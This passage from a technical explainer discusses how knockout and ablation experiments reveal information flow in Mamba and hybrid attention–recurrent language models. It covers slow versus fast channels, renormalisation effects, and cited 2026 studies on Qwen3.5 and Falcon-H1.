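Removing information seems unlikely to improve the model's recall of a fact. The last layer may normally spread some probability over alternative words, and the block may prevent this. The experiment used only prompts that the model already answered correctly, so it can't distinguish better recall from greater confidence in the model's first choice. Testing the block on prompts that the model answers incorrectly would distinguish them. If the probability of the wrong answers also rose to nearly 1, the effect would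 be unrelated to factual knowledge.

### Slow and fast channels

Mamba's structure also allows knockout on selected groups of channels. Channels lose past information at different speeds, determined largely by the model's parameters. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* ranked the channels in each layer by this speed. It called the slowest third "context-dependent" and the fastest third "context-independent", then blocked each group separately between the subject and the last position.

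Blocking the slow channels had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fast channels had little or no effect. For the relation, the first token and the last position, blocking either group had a similar effect.

The subject result follows partly from how quickly channels decay. If a channel keeps 90% of its state at each step, 59% of a token's contribution is left after five steps. If it keeps 20%, only 0.03% is left. A fast-decaying channel therefore carries almost nothing from a subject several tokens back, so blocking it removes almost nothing. The experiment confirms that the subject's information travels through the slow-decaying channels, but it doesn't show that they specialise in facts. The study describes this analysis as correlational.

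### What Mamba says about renormalisation

Blocking the subject lowers the answer's probability in Mamba even though no other entry grows to compensate. Since this drop doesn't require renormalisation, renormalisation is less likely to be the main cause of the subject result in transformers. Blocking the first token has only a weak effect in Mamba, which also fits the explanation that blocking it harms transformers because it is an attention sink.

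Comparing Mamba with GPT-2 can't show how much renormalisation adds to a drop in GPT-2, because the models differ in too many other ways. Mamba has no separate MLP sublayers, and it has a convolution and a gate that GPT-2 lacks. A smaller drop in Mamba could mean that renormalisation had exaggerated the drop in GPT-2, or that Mamba's convolution still carried information between the blocked positions. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 both lack a softmax but respond differently when knockout blocks information flow from the last position to itself, so other design details matter too.

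Like value zeroing, the block in Mamba can disturb the model by leaving an output of unusual size, and the surge in Mamba-1 shows that the consequences can be strange. The study acknowledges that its block isn't a natural condition and that this could account for any change in probability, but argues that the effects are too localised for that to be the likely explanation.

Comparing knockout with value zeroing in one transformer, as described earlier, is a more informative test than adding renormalisation to Mamba, because the entries of Mamba's matrix can be negative and have no fixed sum to restore.

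### Hybrid models have two channels to block

In hybrid models, which mix softmax-attention layers with recurrent ones such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, an ordinary knockout closes only the attention channel.

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, closed each channel in turn. They divided the input into a past part, such as a document, and a current part, such as a question about it. To close the attention channel, they set all scores between the two parts to minus infinity. To close the recurrent channel, they reset the running state to zero at the boundary. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B, which has 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent ones, before and after fine-tuning on each kind of task:

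| What could carry past information | Questions, before | Questions, after | Text game, before | Text game, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels | 30.2% | 34.6% | 27.0% | 78.5% |
| Attention only | 20.2% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 52.0% |
| Recurrent state only | 5.1% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model relies much more on attention than on its recurrent state, and that fine-tuning increases this reliance. But in the text game, the original model kept less than a quarter of its success rate with attention alone, so it needed the recurrent state too. On questions about a document, the model with attention alone kept 63% of its normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document, and 46% when it didn't.

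Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, made a similar cut on simpler tasks. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B process a context, then kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent state. With only the cache, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up an item from a dictionary or list, and with only the recurrent state they kept none. When the context instead included an instruction to answer in a certain language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70–80% of normal accuracy and the cache alone about 1%. After "Answer only in French", a model with only the cache could name French as the requested language but replied in English to a greeting.

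Resetting one channel creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause part of the collapse. As a control, they paired the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, both intact. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language of the second. This is much stronger evidence than the resets alone, for the same reason that donor values were informative in π0.5.

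#### Does retrieval depend only on attention?

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) found that removing attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba models reduced retrieval accuracy to 0%, and concluded that retrieval "depends exclusively on self-attention layers". The experiment shows that attention is necessary, but it doesn't rule out a role for the recurrent layers.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers can help form the query that attention uses. Their models saw eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and had to give the value for one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19 is the first attention layer to retrieve the value. When they set the recurrent outputs in layers 16–18 to zero, layer 19's attention to the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers made up for the loss. When they replaced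 those recurrent outputs at the last position with outputs from a prompt about a different key, the model gave the other key's value in 99% of cases. A test that only removed the recurrent outputs and checked the answer would have missed their role.

Zeng and colleagues also show why removing a layer's output differs from blocking an edge. Zeroing the first three recurrent layers lowered accuracy to 1%, but replacing them with a linear map that treats each token separately restored it to 100%. For this task, the layers were therefore needed for what they do to each token, not for moving information between tokens, and zeroing alone could not have distinguished the two.

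Recurrent layers can sometimes retrieve information themselves. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, gave models stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. The step from "Alice" to "garden" happened mostly in attention layers. But in four of seven hybrid models, writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the answer matching that fact by 1.3 to 2.7. There are no attention edges to block at that depth, so only an intervention on the recurrent state can detect this retrieval.
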